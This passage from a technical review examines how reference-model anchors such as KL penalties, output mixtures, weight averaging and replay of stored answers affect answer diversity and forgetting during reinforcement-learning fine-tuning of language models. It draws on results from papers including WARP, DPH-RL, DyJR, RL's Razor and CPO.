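Mixing helped most when the trainable policy often missed the required format. The reward depends only on the mixture's answers, so training puts little pressure on the trainable policy to learn what the reference already supplies. Removing the reference after training can therefore hurt performance, as it did with the smallest model on cn_k12. On MMLU, where the trainable policy rarely got the format wrong, it did better without the reference at every model size.

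Gan and Zhu also tried the original Instruct model as the reference on cn_k12. Accuracy started much lower than with the SFT model as the reference and never quite caught up. Much of LAPO's advantage therefore seems to come from adding what the SFT model had learned about the format, which is a different benefit from keeping a policy near its starting point. All the tests used the kinds of problem on which the models had trained.

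### Which mixture worked better?

Gan and Zhu also compared the two kinds of mixture directly, on 500 cn_k12 problems. They mixed the original 1.5B Instruct model, which scored zero because it never used the required format, with its SFT version, which solved 39.8%. Neither model had gone through reinforcement learning.

| Share given to the SFT model | Solved by averaging logits | Solved by averaging probabilities |
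|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 50.4% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 55.6% | 47.2% |
| 60% | 47.6% | 50.6% |
| 70% | 45.4% | 46.2% |

The best result was 55.6% from mixing logits and 50.6% from mixing probabilities. Both are well above either model alone. Choosing one model for each answer could never achieve this. Mixing by token let the SFT model supply the format and the original model contribute to the reasoning.

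The sudden jump for averaged probabilities probably comes from greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token. If the original model has a 60% share of the mixture and is certain of its next token, the program picks that token whatever the SFT model predicts. When logits are averaged instead, a confident model can outweigh a less confident one even if the confident model has the smaller share. Greedy decoding also removes the effect of the arithmetic mixture's probability floor, which matters only when the program samples tokens. This experiment therefore provides little evidence about which mixture better preserves rare behaviour.

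The same comparison inside LAPO gave a similar result. With the 3B model on MATH, averaging logits started about 11 points ahead of averaging probabilities and stayed 2 to 5 points ahead for most of the 40 training steps.

### Averaging the weights

Running two networks is expensive, so developers often average the networks themselves. If θ stands for all the trained policy's weights and θ0 for the reference's, the new network has the weights

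wθ + (1 − w)θ0.

A model made by averaging two models' weights takes no more compute to run than either original. But a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so the averaged model's output doesn't have to lie between the outputs of the originals. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by a × b. It returns its input unchanged when both weights are 1 and when both are −1. Averaging those two networks sets both weights to 0, so the new network always outputs 0. Two models can therefore produce exactly the same output while the model made by averaging their weights produces a different one, which can't happen when averaging probabilities or logits.

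Averaging the weights comes much closer to averaging the outputs when fine-tuning has changed the weights only slightly. If a and b go from 1 and 1 to 1.1 and 1.2, the multiplier rises from 1 to 1.32. The averaged weights give 1.155, while the average of the two multipliers is 1.16. For small changes, averaging a language model's weights is therefore roughly the same as averaging its logits, and produces something near a geometric mixture. When Liu and colleagues tried this with Zephyr-7B, it worked, but the quality was somewhat lower than when they averaged the logits.

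Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, made the method popular for image classifiers under the name WiSE-FT. They point out that if fine-tuning changes only the last, linear layer, averaging weights is exactly the same as averaging outputs. Averaging every layer of two networks typically gives accuracy no better than a random network's, but it can work when the networks share part of their training history. In their experiments, accuracy stayed high all along the line between the original and fine-tuned weights. For classifiers fine-tuned on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, WiSE-FT raised accuracy on five altered versions of the task by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 1.6 points. They recommend averaging the two models equally when there is no other information.

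Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) then tested weight averaging on language models in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. The "alignment tax" is the loss of older abilities during training on human preferences. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B to be helpful and harmless, mostly by sampling several answers to each prompt and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got worse. Averaging the weights with those from before this training gave a better trade-off between reward and older abilities than nearly every alternative, including stopping early and penalising changes in the weights. They reached similar conclusions when they compared averaging with KL penalties under PPO. On two of three benchmarks, averaging also beat retraining on samples of the original pre-training data.

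*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) applied weight averaging to Google's Gemma 7B in three ways. It kept each policy near a moving average of its own weights, merged separately trained policies, and averaged the merged model with the starting model. Lowering w, the merged model's share of that last average, reduced KL divergence from the starting model proportionally more than it reduced reward. The averaged models earned more reward at a given KL divergence than the checkpoints from training did.

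Ramé and colleagues measured forgetting indirectly, using KL divergence. They also tested the finished model on standard benchmarks, where it scored 31.0 on MATH and 57.6 on MMLU, compared with 25.6 and 56.4 for Google's released Gemma 7B 1.1. That release was trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. The full method repeats the three steps, each time starting from a model 30% of the way from the previous start to the merged policy, so the anchor gradually moves.

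### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later results are mixed. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured forgetting by counting questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it, correcting for lucky guesses. An average score can miss this forgetting because newly learned facts offset the forgotten ones. They conclude that merging models does not reliably reduce forgetting.

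*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) averaged the weights of fine-tuned reward models with their pre-trained weights. In one setting, w = 0.75 helped somewhat, but smaller values of w made performance substantially worse than the fine-tuned model's, both on the kind of data used in training and on a different kind. The damage was more pronounced in two other settings.

Averaging still works well in some cases. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a vision model fine-tuned to recognise 200 kinds of bird. Averaging it equally with its starting model raised accuracy on a separate set of birds from 71.6% to 82.3%, and on the original 200 from 91.1% to 91.5%. However, the training was supervised, and the two tasks are closely related.

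Because there is no general guarantee, developers have to test candidate values of w. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) describes such a search for models that stop writing out their reasoning after supervised fine-tuning. The search tries a small grid of mixtures of the fine-tuned and original models. Of the mixtures that recover the reasoning and keep the gains on the new task, it picks the one closest to the fine-tuned model.

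Models trained by reinforcement learning may be easier to average than supervised ones. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) merged models trained for different tasks. With plain averaging, the models trained by reinforcement learning lost a mean of 17% of their performance, and the supervised ones lost 22%. With TIES, a method that reduces conflicts between the models' weight changes, the losses were 7.1% and 19%. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) merged three agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. Its specialised merging method raised instruction-following accuracy by about 1.5 points over that starting model, but with agents based on a smaller Llama model, every merging method lost some of this ability.

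Both of these experiments merge trained models with each other rather than averaging one with its starting model. *Model Merging* (2026) describes averaging with the starting model as a common way to recover lost skills, though perhaps less systematically studied than other uses of merging. The most direct evidence on language models trained for reward still comes from Lin et al. and Ramé et al., whose work predates the recent long training runs for reasoning. Those runs can move the weights much further, which makes the approximation behind weight averaging less dependable.

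## Which anchors keep the variety of the starting model's answers?

Training for reward can make a model more accurate while narrowing the range of its answers. Researchers track this with three measures:

- Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct. Some papers average it over many sampled answers, and others use one greedy answer.
- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.
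- A strategy count is the number of distinct methods in a set of answers to the same problem.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This increases with p, so pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls only when both are averaged over several problems. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@16 falls to 50%.

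This can happen when a model settles on one method per problem and the method works on only some of the problems. But pass@k counts solved problems, so it doesn't measure how many methods the model used. It also counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 12% of the problems within 128 attempts.

### When the optimum itself lacks variety

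GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty may itself concentrate on one kind of answer. When it does, the loss of variety isn't due to poor training, and better optimisation won't fix it.

Their argument has one part for unequal rewards, which rests on the exponential optimum described earlier, and another for equal rewards. With β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e¹⁰⁰. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every action keeps a nonzero probability. However, that probability can be far too small to matter.

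If the better answer starts out less likely, β determines which answer dominates. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, two answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model makes the first 6.7 times as likely as the second. The second becomes more likely than the first only when β is below about 0.13.

If two answers have equal rewards, they keep the odds the starting model gave them, whatever β is and under either direction of KL. When the rewards differ, the direction sets how quickly the probability of the worse answer falls toward zero as the gap grows relative to β. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the common belief that reverse KL picks one peak while forward KL covers them all comes from cases where the model is too simple to match its target. A flexible model can match the same target under either direction.

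Their standard for variety requires more than preserving the starting model's variety. They call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. If the starting model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, a policy that keeps those odds fails their test, even though it has lost none of the original variety.

Their own experiment also shows more collapse than the optimum explains. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. In most runs that answer was 1, which the starting model favoured, but the optimum would have kept the original odds. The training dynamics may explain this. In a simple policy with one logit per answer, the reward raises a correct answer's logit at a rate of π(a) × (1 − p), where p is the total probability of all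 correct answers. The more common correct answer's logit therefore grows faster for as long as the model still makes mistakes, and a weak penalty is slow to restore the original odds, so better optimisation would help in this case.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of good answers. It finds the good answer z that the reference makes most likely and gives every other good answer y the reward

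R(z) + β[ln π0(z) − ln π0(y)].

All good answers then have the same probability at the reverse-KL optimum, because the added term cancels the reference out of the penalty on good answers and leaves a bonus for randomness among them. MARA therefore evens out the starting model's proportions instead of preserving them. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related remedy that divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so rare successes earn more.

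### What binary rewards change

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that when every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, a policy that always repeats one correct answer earns as much as one that varies among all the correct answers. A reverse KL penalty breaks the tie. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches what the paper calls the filtered model, the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled.

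With binary rewards, reverse KL, forward KL, JS and skew reverse KL all have the same optimum at a given accuracy. By the general solution given earlier, the ratio π/π0 at the optimum depends only on an answer's reward. Two possible rewards give two ratios, and the policy's accuracy on the problem determines both. None of these divergences lowers the success rate on any training problem, so pass@k can't fall on those problems either.

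Pass@k does fall in practice, so something must keep training from reaching this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to misspecification: the network can't represent the filtered model, so training has to settle for another policy. In the paper's toy example, three of five possible answers are correct. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, while another is right 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single answer. Their reverse KL divergences from the starting model are 0.44 and 1.22. When β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064, the penalty is weak enough that the second policy scores higher for its small gain in accuracy, despite its large loss of variety.

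The same thing can happen with methods. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and they succeed 90% and 80% of the time. If training can pick out the correct answers within each method, the filtered model uses them 53% and 47% of the time. If training can change only how often the model uses each method, their success rates act as rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. With β = 0.01, the model uses the second method 0.0045% of the time.

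The paper treats misspecification as the usual case, while GX-Chen and colleagues treat large models as flexible enough to approach the optimum. One way to avoid the problem is to train the policy on correct answers sampled from the starting model. This minimises forward KL from the filtered model to the policy, which rewards covering all the correct answers.

### DPH-RL: rehearsing what the model already knew

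*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called DPH-RL. Before training, the starting model attempts each problem eight times. Problems it nearly always solves go into a rehearsal set, and the rest go into an exploration set. The policy trains for reward on the exploration set, with no divergence penalty. On the rehearsal set, it gets no reward and trains only to reduce its divergence from the starting model, calculated on stored correct answers.

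Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on BIRD, a set of questions to answer with SQL database queries. It was then tested on BIRD, on Spider, which uses other databases, and on six sets of mathematics problems. The mathematics column averages pass@k, with k between 8 and 64 depending on the test.

| Method | BIRD, greedy | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
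| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On BIRD, every method raised greedy accuracy by at least 16 points but lowered pass@16, and reverse KL kept as much pass@16 as forward KL. DPH-RL's benefit appears on Spider and especially in mathematics, where reverse KL did worse than no penalty.

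Training on mathematics produced a similar pattern. Llama's average pass@k fell from 55.1 to 51.8 with GRPO and 49.6 with reverse KL, but only to 54.4 with forward KL and 54.2 with JS. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average instead rose from 65.4 to about 68 with GRPO, DAPO or reverse KL, and to between 70 and 71 with either version of DPH-RL.

Li, Zhou and colleagues taught a model to write SQL in five marked styles, then trained it for reward and sampled 32 answers per question. With reverse KL, most answers used one style, while with forward KL the model kept using several.

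### DyJR: rehearsing recent successes

*DyJR* keeps correct answers from the last eight training steps, so its reference is a set of recent policies rather than the starting model. Each step trains the policy for reward on 4,096 new answers and uses 512 stored ones only for a Jensen-Shannon penalty.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 34.1% over three runs, compared with 29.8% for GRPO without a penalty and 31.3% for one run of DPH-RL. To count strategies, the researchers sampled 16 solutions to each of 50 problems and had another language model group them by method.

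| Model | Problems with at least two strategies | Mean number of strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78% | 2.6 |
| GRPO | 12% | 1.3 |
| DyJR | 58% | 2.2 |

The count includes coherent strategies that lead to wrong answers, so some of the strategies GRPO lost may not have been worth keeping. But on Beyond AIME, a hard test, DyJR's pass@k stayed above GRPO's and was still improving at 1,024 attempts, which suggests some of the variety it kept was useful.

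According to the paper, DyJR's penalty only approximates JS divergence. The exact formula needs samples from the whole reference distribution, but DyJR stores only correct answers. It also compares each stored answer with the policy that wrote it, without calculating probabilities under the combined reference.

### Rehearsal or divergence?

DPH-RL and DyJR change two things at once, replacing ordinary reverse KL with a different divergence and training on stored correct answers. The reverse KL baseline in DPH-RL's experiments used no stored answers, since its penalty came from the policy's own output. ARMOR also trains on stored correct answers, but treats them as part of the reward.

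Minimising forward KL on stored answers means raising their log-probability, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe this version as a form of experience replay. JS works differently. The next table gives the multiplier on ∇ log π for a stored token when the token's probability has fallen to a fraction r of its old value. Positive values raise the token's probability. DyJR's formula gives twice the JS figures.

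| r | Forward KL | JS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.085 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.020 |

Forward KL pushes a stored token's probability up even if training hasn't lowered it. JS does so only after training has lowered it, and the push weakens as the probability approaches zero, as in the earlier calculations.

In ablations, Li, Zhou and colleagues tried α-divergences, a family that runs from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1, on stored answers. Spider pass@16 was 80.1 at α = 0.2, 83.6 at α = 0.8 and 85.7 with forward KL, so the choice of divergence matters. But in mathematics, α = 0.2 scored 57.9, only 3 points below forward KL and more than 9 points above the ordinary reverse KL penalty. Most of the improvement over the ordinary penalty seems to come from how DPH-RL uses its data.

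The amount of rehearsal matters too. Keeping JS but rehearsing all 8,958 training problems instead of 2,248, and also training on all of them for reward, raised pass@16 to 76.6 on BIRD, higher than before training, and to 90.3 on Spider. But greedy accuracy on BIRD fell to 57.4, below GRPO's. More rehearsal doesn't always preserve more variety. A version that rehearsed only 692 problems, each with all eight of its answers, had higher pass@16 than the version with 2,248.

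The most direct test, in *DyJR*, compares two rules for storing answers and two ways of using them, with the same replay budget. One rule stores answers only from problems on which all eight attempts succeeded. The other starts with those problems and adds harder ones until it has enough answers.

| Stored answers | Used for more reward training | Used for a JS penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Only from fully solved problems | 30.1 | 30.4 |
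| From harder problems too | 32.6 | 34.1 |

Storing a wider range of answers added 2.5 to 3.7 points, while switching from reward training to JS added 0.3 to 1.5. All but the best score come from single runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Replacing JS with forward KL lowered DyJR's average from 34.1 to 32.5, but the coefficient was left unchanged and forward KL constrains the model much more strongly, so this doesn't show that JS is the better divergence. With JS, changing the coefficient from 0.05 also lowered the average, to 32.7 at 0.01 and 30.9 at 0.2. Using the starting model as the reference gave 31.7, so DyJR's accuracy also depends on anchoring to recent policies.

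These results are compatible with the finding that JS protects less than reverse KL at equal β. DPH-RL's best JS run used a coefficient of 0.2, twenty times the 0.01 used for reverse KL. With both coefficients at 0.01, BIRD pass@16 was 68.1 for JS and 71.8 for reverse KL. DPH-RL also applies its JS penalty to problems that earn no reward during training, where no reward can outweigh it. A fairer test of the divergences would calculate each one over the full vocabulary on the same stored answers and tune its coefficient separately.

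### When one strategy wins

Huang, Xu and Li study a more drastic failure, in which accuracy rises for a while, then drops abruptly. They observe it with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and with GRPO plus a KL or JS penalty. They define a strategy as a group of answers that training makes more or less likely together, and find that these groups largely match recognisable solution methods.

Their theorem on penalties, mentioned earlier for the two KL divergences, also covers JS. It treats the mix of answers within each strategy as fixed, as in the two-method example above, so each strategy has its own reward. For each divergence, they derive a reward gap large enough to guarantee near-total collapse. The next table applies their formulas to the earlier 50–50 example, with collapse again meaning a fall to 1%. The last column gives the gap at which collapse actually happens.

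| Penalty | Gap that guarantees collapse | Gap at which collapse occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 4.6β | 4.6β |
| Forward KL | 50β | 49.5β |
| JS | 69β | 1.8β |

The bound in the JS guarantee is very loose, so the guarantee doesn't make JS the safest choice. At equal β, JS allows collapse at a smaller gap than the other two.

The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, another language model suggests four methods for each problem, and the policy attempts the problem with each one. A balancing penalty then measures how much the log-probability of correct answers has risen under each method since the start of training. It turns the four increases into shares with a softmax and penalises unequal shares. If one method has gained 2 nats and the others nothing, the shares are 71% and about 10% each. Before multiplication by its coefficient, the penalty pushes the first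 method down with a strength of 0.46 and each of the others up with 0.15. There is no penalty when all four methods gain equally, so the policy can still improve.

| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3 | 40.0 | 81.6 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with KL | 43.3 | 40.0 | 82.2 | 42.3 |
| GRPO with JS | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.8 | 44.8 |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7 | 48.3 | 86.8 | 47.9 |

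On AIME 2026, with four attempts at each of 30 problems, Mesh Learning got 16 more answers right out of 120 than GRPO did. Its advantage was larger with more attempts, at 32.6 points over the baselines for pass@128. The suggestions alone brought little or no improvement, so the balancing penalty seems to be the important part. Huang, Xu and Li prove that Mesh Learning keeps every strategy at a nonzero probability if a balanced equilibrium exists, but they don't claim that one always does, and the probability could still be negligible.

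### Does lost variety matter if the answers are correct?

Someone who wants a single answer to a question with one right answer loses nothing of value if the model always uses the same reliable method. Keeping more variety can even make that answer worse, as it did when DPH-RL rehearsed every problem. Huang, Xu and Li also found an exception to their account of collapse in GPQA, a multiple-choice test. The link they draw between accuracy and the number of strategies assumes that different problems rarely share an answer. GPQA problems often share one because each has only four options, so a model can concentrate on one strategy without its accuracy collapsing.

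A method that works on the training problems may still fail on others. After GRPO training on BIRD, Llama's greedy accuracy on Spider rose from 71.0 to 73.0, while its pass@16 fell from 93.2 to 80.6. A user who takes the first query is slightly better off, but one who can run 16 queries and recognise the right result now fails on about one question in five instead of one in fifteen.

Variety also helps training, because a policy can't learn from a success it never samples. Huang, Xu and Li probed collapsed models with prompts and found that other strategies had become harder to reach, so the change went beyond which method came first. In other tasks, variety is part of the goal. GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on models that design drug molecules, where the aim is to find many different candidates within a fixed number of expensive evaluations. On one task, it raised the average number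 of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834.

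## Which anchors keep skills on prompts that training never visits?

In Li, Zhou and colleagues' SQL experiment, Llama's mathematics scores fell, and they fell more with a reverse KL penalty than without one. The penalty compared the fine-tuned model with the starting model only on SQL questions.

### Identical in training, different elsewhere

Suppose a model has two adjustable weights, a and b, which both start at 0. On maths problems, the log-odds of a right answer are a + b. On requests for a poem, the log-odds of a good poem are 2 + a − b. So the starting model solves half the problems and writes a good poem 88% of the time. Training on maths then raises a + b to 3, which many combinations of a and b can produce.

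| Final weights | Maths problems solved | Reverse KL on maths prompts | Good poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3, b = 0 | 95% | 0.50 | 99% |
| a = 1.5, b = 1.5 | 95% | 0.50 | 88% |
| a = 0, b = 3 | 95% | 0.50 | 27% |

These policies behave identically on every maths prompt, so no divergence or clipping rule that uses only those prompts can distinguish them. A larger β would limit improvement at maths without favouring the policies that still write good poems.

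Plain gradient descent would end at the middle row, because a and b always receive the same gradient. That policy still writes good poems, even though nothing protects this skill. But if the log-odds of a good poem were 2 − a − b, every policy in the table would write good poems only 27% of the time. The KL divergence on maths prompts would then predict the loss of poetry skill exactly, since both depend only on a + b.

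Whether a penalty on the training prompts protects other skills therefore depends on how the network shares weights among tasks, which researchers have to find out by experiment. Two of the earlier methods don't depend on a choice of prompts. The arithmetic mixture's probability floor holds on every prompt, and weight averaging affects every prompt but provides no floor.

### Small changes and little forgetting

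Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They tried dozens of settings, all without a KL penalty, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual accuracy and programming. GRPO improved the new skill and left the old scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but caused much more forgetting, especially when the new task was mathematics.

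To find out what predicts forgetting, they used an image classifier small enough to train hundreds of times. It first learned to recognise clothes and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes.

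| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the digits | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the digits | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the digits | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites comes from this classifier. For the language models, forward KL on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates. The two directions of KL predict forgetting almost equally well, so the table gives little reason to prefer either as a penalty.

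An experiment also tested whether a smaller KL prevents forgetting, which a correlation alone can't show. Supervised training on the fully accurate labels calculated to be closest to the starting classifier's own predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

They argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model because it is on-policy, meaning that it trains on answers from the current model. For rewards of 1 and 0, they treat training as two repeated steps. The first removes wrong answers from the current policy and rescales the probabilities of the rest, and the second fits the network to the result. They prove that, among the always-correct policies the network can represent, this process leads to the one with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. Supervised examples from another source may pull the model towards a distant policy.

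The proof assumes that each fit is nearly exact and that the set of possible policies has a convenient mathematical form. Neural networks generally lack that form, and ordinary training takes small gradient steps, which in the simple policy from the previous section favour whichever correct answer is already more common. On-policy training may therefore stay fairly close to the starting model without finding the closest solution.

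### On-policy data or the KL penalty?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the KL penalty explains why reinforcement learning forgets less. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown number puzzle. They then tested each trained model on the other two tasks, on MATH and on two sets of safety prompts. The next table shows the results for the two larger models in percentage points. The supervised runs used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as training data.

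| Model and new task | Supervised: gain on the task | Supervised: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
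| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing it left the balance between gain and loss about the same, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. Clipping can't explain why the models forgot little either, because the runs updated the policy immediately after sampling each group of answers. REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, learned less than GRPO but also forgot little in most cases. On-policy data is therefore the most likely cause of the low forgetting.

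Another of their experiments complicates the theory in *RL's Razor*. They sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. The starting model with its wrong answers removed is the nearest always-correct policy, so by that theory this training should cause little forgetting. But when Llama-3.2-1B was trained this way on MMLU, its scores on other tasks fell by an average of 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. Its forward KL from the starting model reached 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. Training on a small, fixed set of answers probably moved the model well past the distribution they came from. When the researchers sampled new answers at the start of each epoch, accuracy was comparable to or higher than that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with mild or no forgetting.

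Chen and colleagues also found that KL on the new task predicted forgetting less well than it did in *RL's Razor*. The correlation was 0.52 across all their models, methods and tasks. For example, Qwen-1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks at a KL of only 3.0 after training on its own MMLU answers, while Llama-1B lost nothing at a KL of 70.6 after GRPO training on Countdown. Developers therefore can't assume that a KL that was safe on one task will be safe on the next.

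### When reinforcement learning does forget

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests understated forgetting because the models already knew the kinds of task involved. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text, on five recent datasets in turn: medical images, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts.

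They prove a bound on how much average reward a model can lose on an earlier task. Let B be the largest possible difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and H the maximum answer length in tokens. Let D be the average forward KL per token from the old policy to the new one, measured on the old task's prompts and the old policy's answers. Then

change in average reward ≤ B × √(HD/2).

In the proof, average reward can change by at most B times the total variation between the two policies' distributions of complete answers. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The KL for a complete answer is the sum of the KLs for its tokens, or HD.

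The bound is very loose for long answers. If B = 1 and H = 1,000, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 percentage points requires a D of at most 0.00002 nats, and once D reaches 0.002 the bound allows any loss. It does show that KL should be measured on the old prompts, since KL on the current task gives no such guarantee unless the old and new prompts are similar.

Their method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), tries to limit D without storing old prompts. Close to the old policy, D is approximately

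½ Σ Fₖ × (change in weight k)²,

if interactions between weights are ignored. Fₖ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the old policy's log-probabilities respond to weight k. Calculating it requires the old prompts, so CPO estimates which weights have a large Fₖ from how far each one moved while the model was learning the old task. A weight that strongly affects the answers tends to receive larger updates, although the reward and noise in the gradient also matter.

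1. After each task, the code finds the weights that moved furthest in each part of the network and adds them to a protected set.
2. During the next task, it adds a penalty proportional to the average absolute change in the protected weights since the last checkpoint.

The next table compares average accuracy on each task immediately after training on it with average accuracy at the end of the sequence.

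| Model and method | Just after each task | After all five tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2B, GRPO with KL on current prompts | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |
| 2B, GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 | 14.8 |
| 2B, CPO | 65.3 | 53.8 | 11.5 |
| 4B, GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4B, GRPO with KL on current prompts | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| 4B, GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| 4B, CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |
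| 8B, GRPO | 66.1 | 56.6 | 9.5 |
| 8B, GSPO | 69.4 | 55.6 | 13.8 |
| 8B, CPO | 69.2 | 67.5 | 1.8 |

CPO prevented most of the loss in the two larger models but much less of it in the smallest. Luo and colleagues' results are more favourable to a KL penalty on current prompts than their conclusion that it fails to prevent forgetting. The loss was smaller with the penalty at both sizes they tested. The 4B model learned almost as much with the penalty as without it and finished 3.7 points higher. The 2B model learned much less with the penalty, which could explain part of its smaller loss, and finished 2 points lower.

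The ablations only partly support the theory behind CPO. Protecting a random set of weights barely changed final accuracy for the 4B model, so it matters which weights CPO selects. But the formula for D contains squared changes, and penalising squared changes in the selected weights raised final accuracy only from 55.9% to 57.4%. Penalising absolute changes, which encourages many of the weights not to move at all, raised it to 67.3%. Much of CPO's success therefore seems to come from penalising absolute changes, which doesn't follow from the formula.

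### Do these findings conflict?

All three papers found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In the 4B experiment, supervised fine-tuning ended at 40.3%, below every reinforcement-learning method. The papers disagree about whether reinforcement learning causes so little forgetting that developers can ignore it.

How much a model forgets seems to depend partly on how far it has to move. In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when they moved the new target further from the policy's starting point. Luo and colleagues chose tasks on which the starting model did badly and assigned low probability to the correct answers, so learning them probably requires larger changes.

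The skills at risk also differed. The 4B model learned navigation during the experiment, reaching 85.9% with GSPO, and its score fell to 59.6% after training on one more task. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* tested abilities the models already had before the experiments, which may be harder to lose than one learned a few hundred steps earlier.

But older abilities also suffered. The 4B model's average across 11 outside test scores fell from 59.5 to 50.9 after training on all five tasks with GSPO, while CPO raised it to 64.3. CPO's higher average still includes a drop from 68.2 to 49.4 on RealworldQA, a test about everyday scenes, alongside a rise from 56.9 to 73.9 on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics.

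One apparent conflict comes from a misreading of *RL's Razor*. Luo and colleagues describe the paper as partly crediting the KL penalty for the reduced forgetting, but its language-model runs had no penalty. The paper found that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting, which doesn't imply that adding a KL penalty will prevent it.

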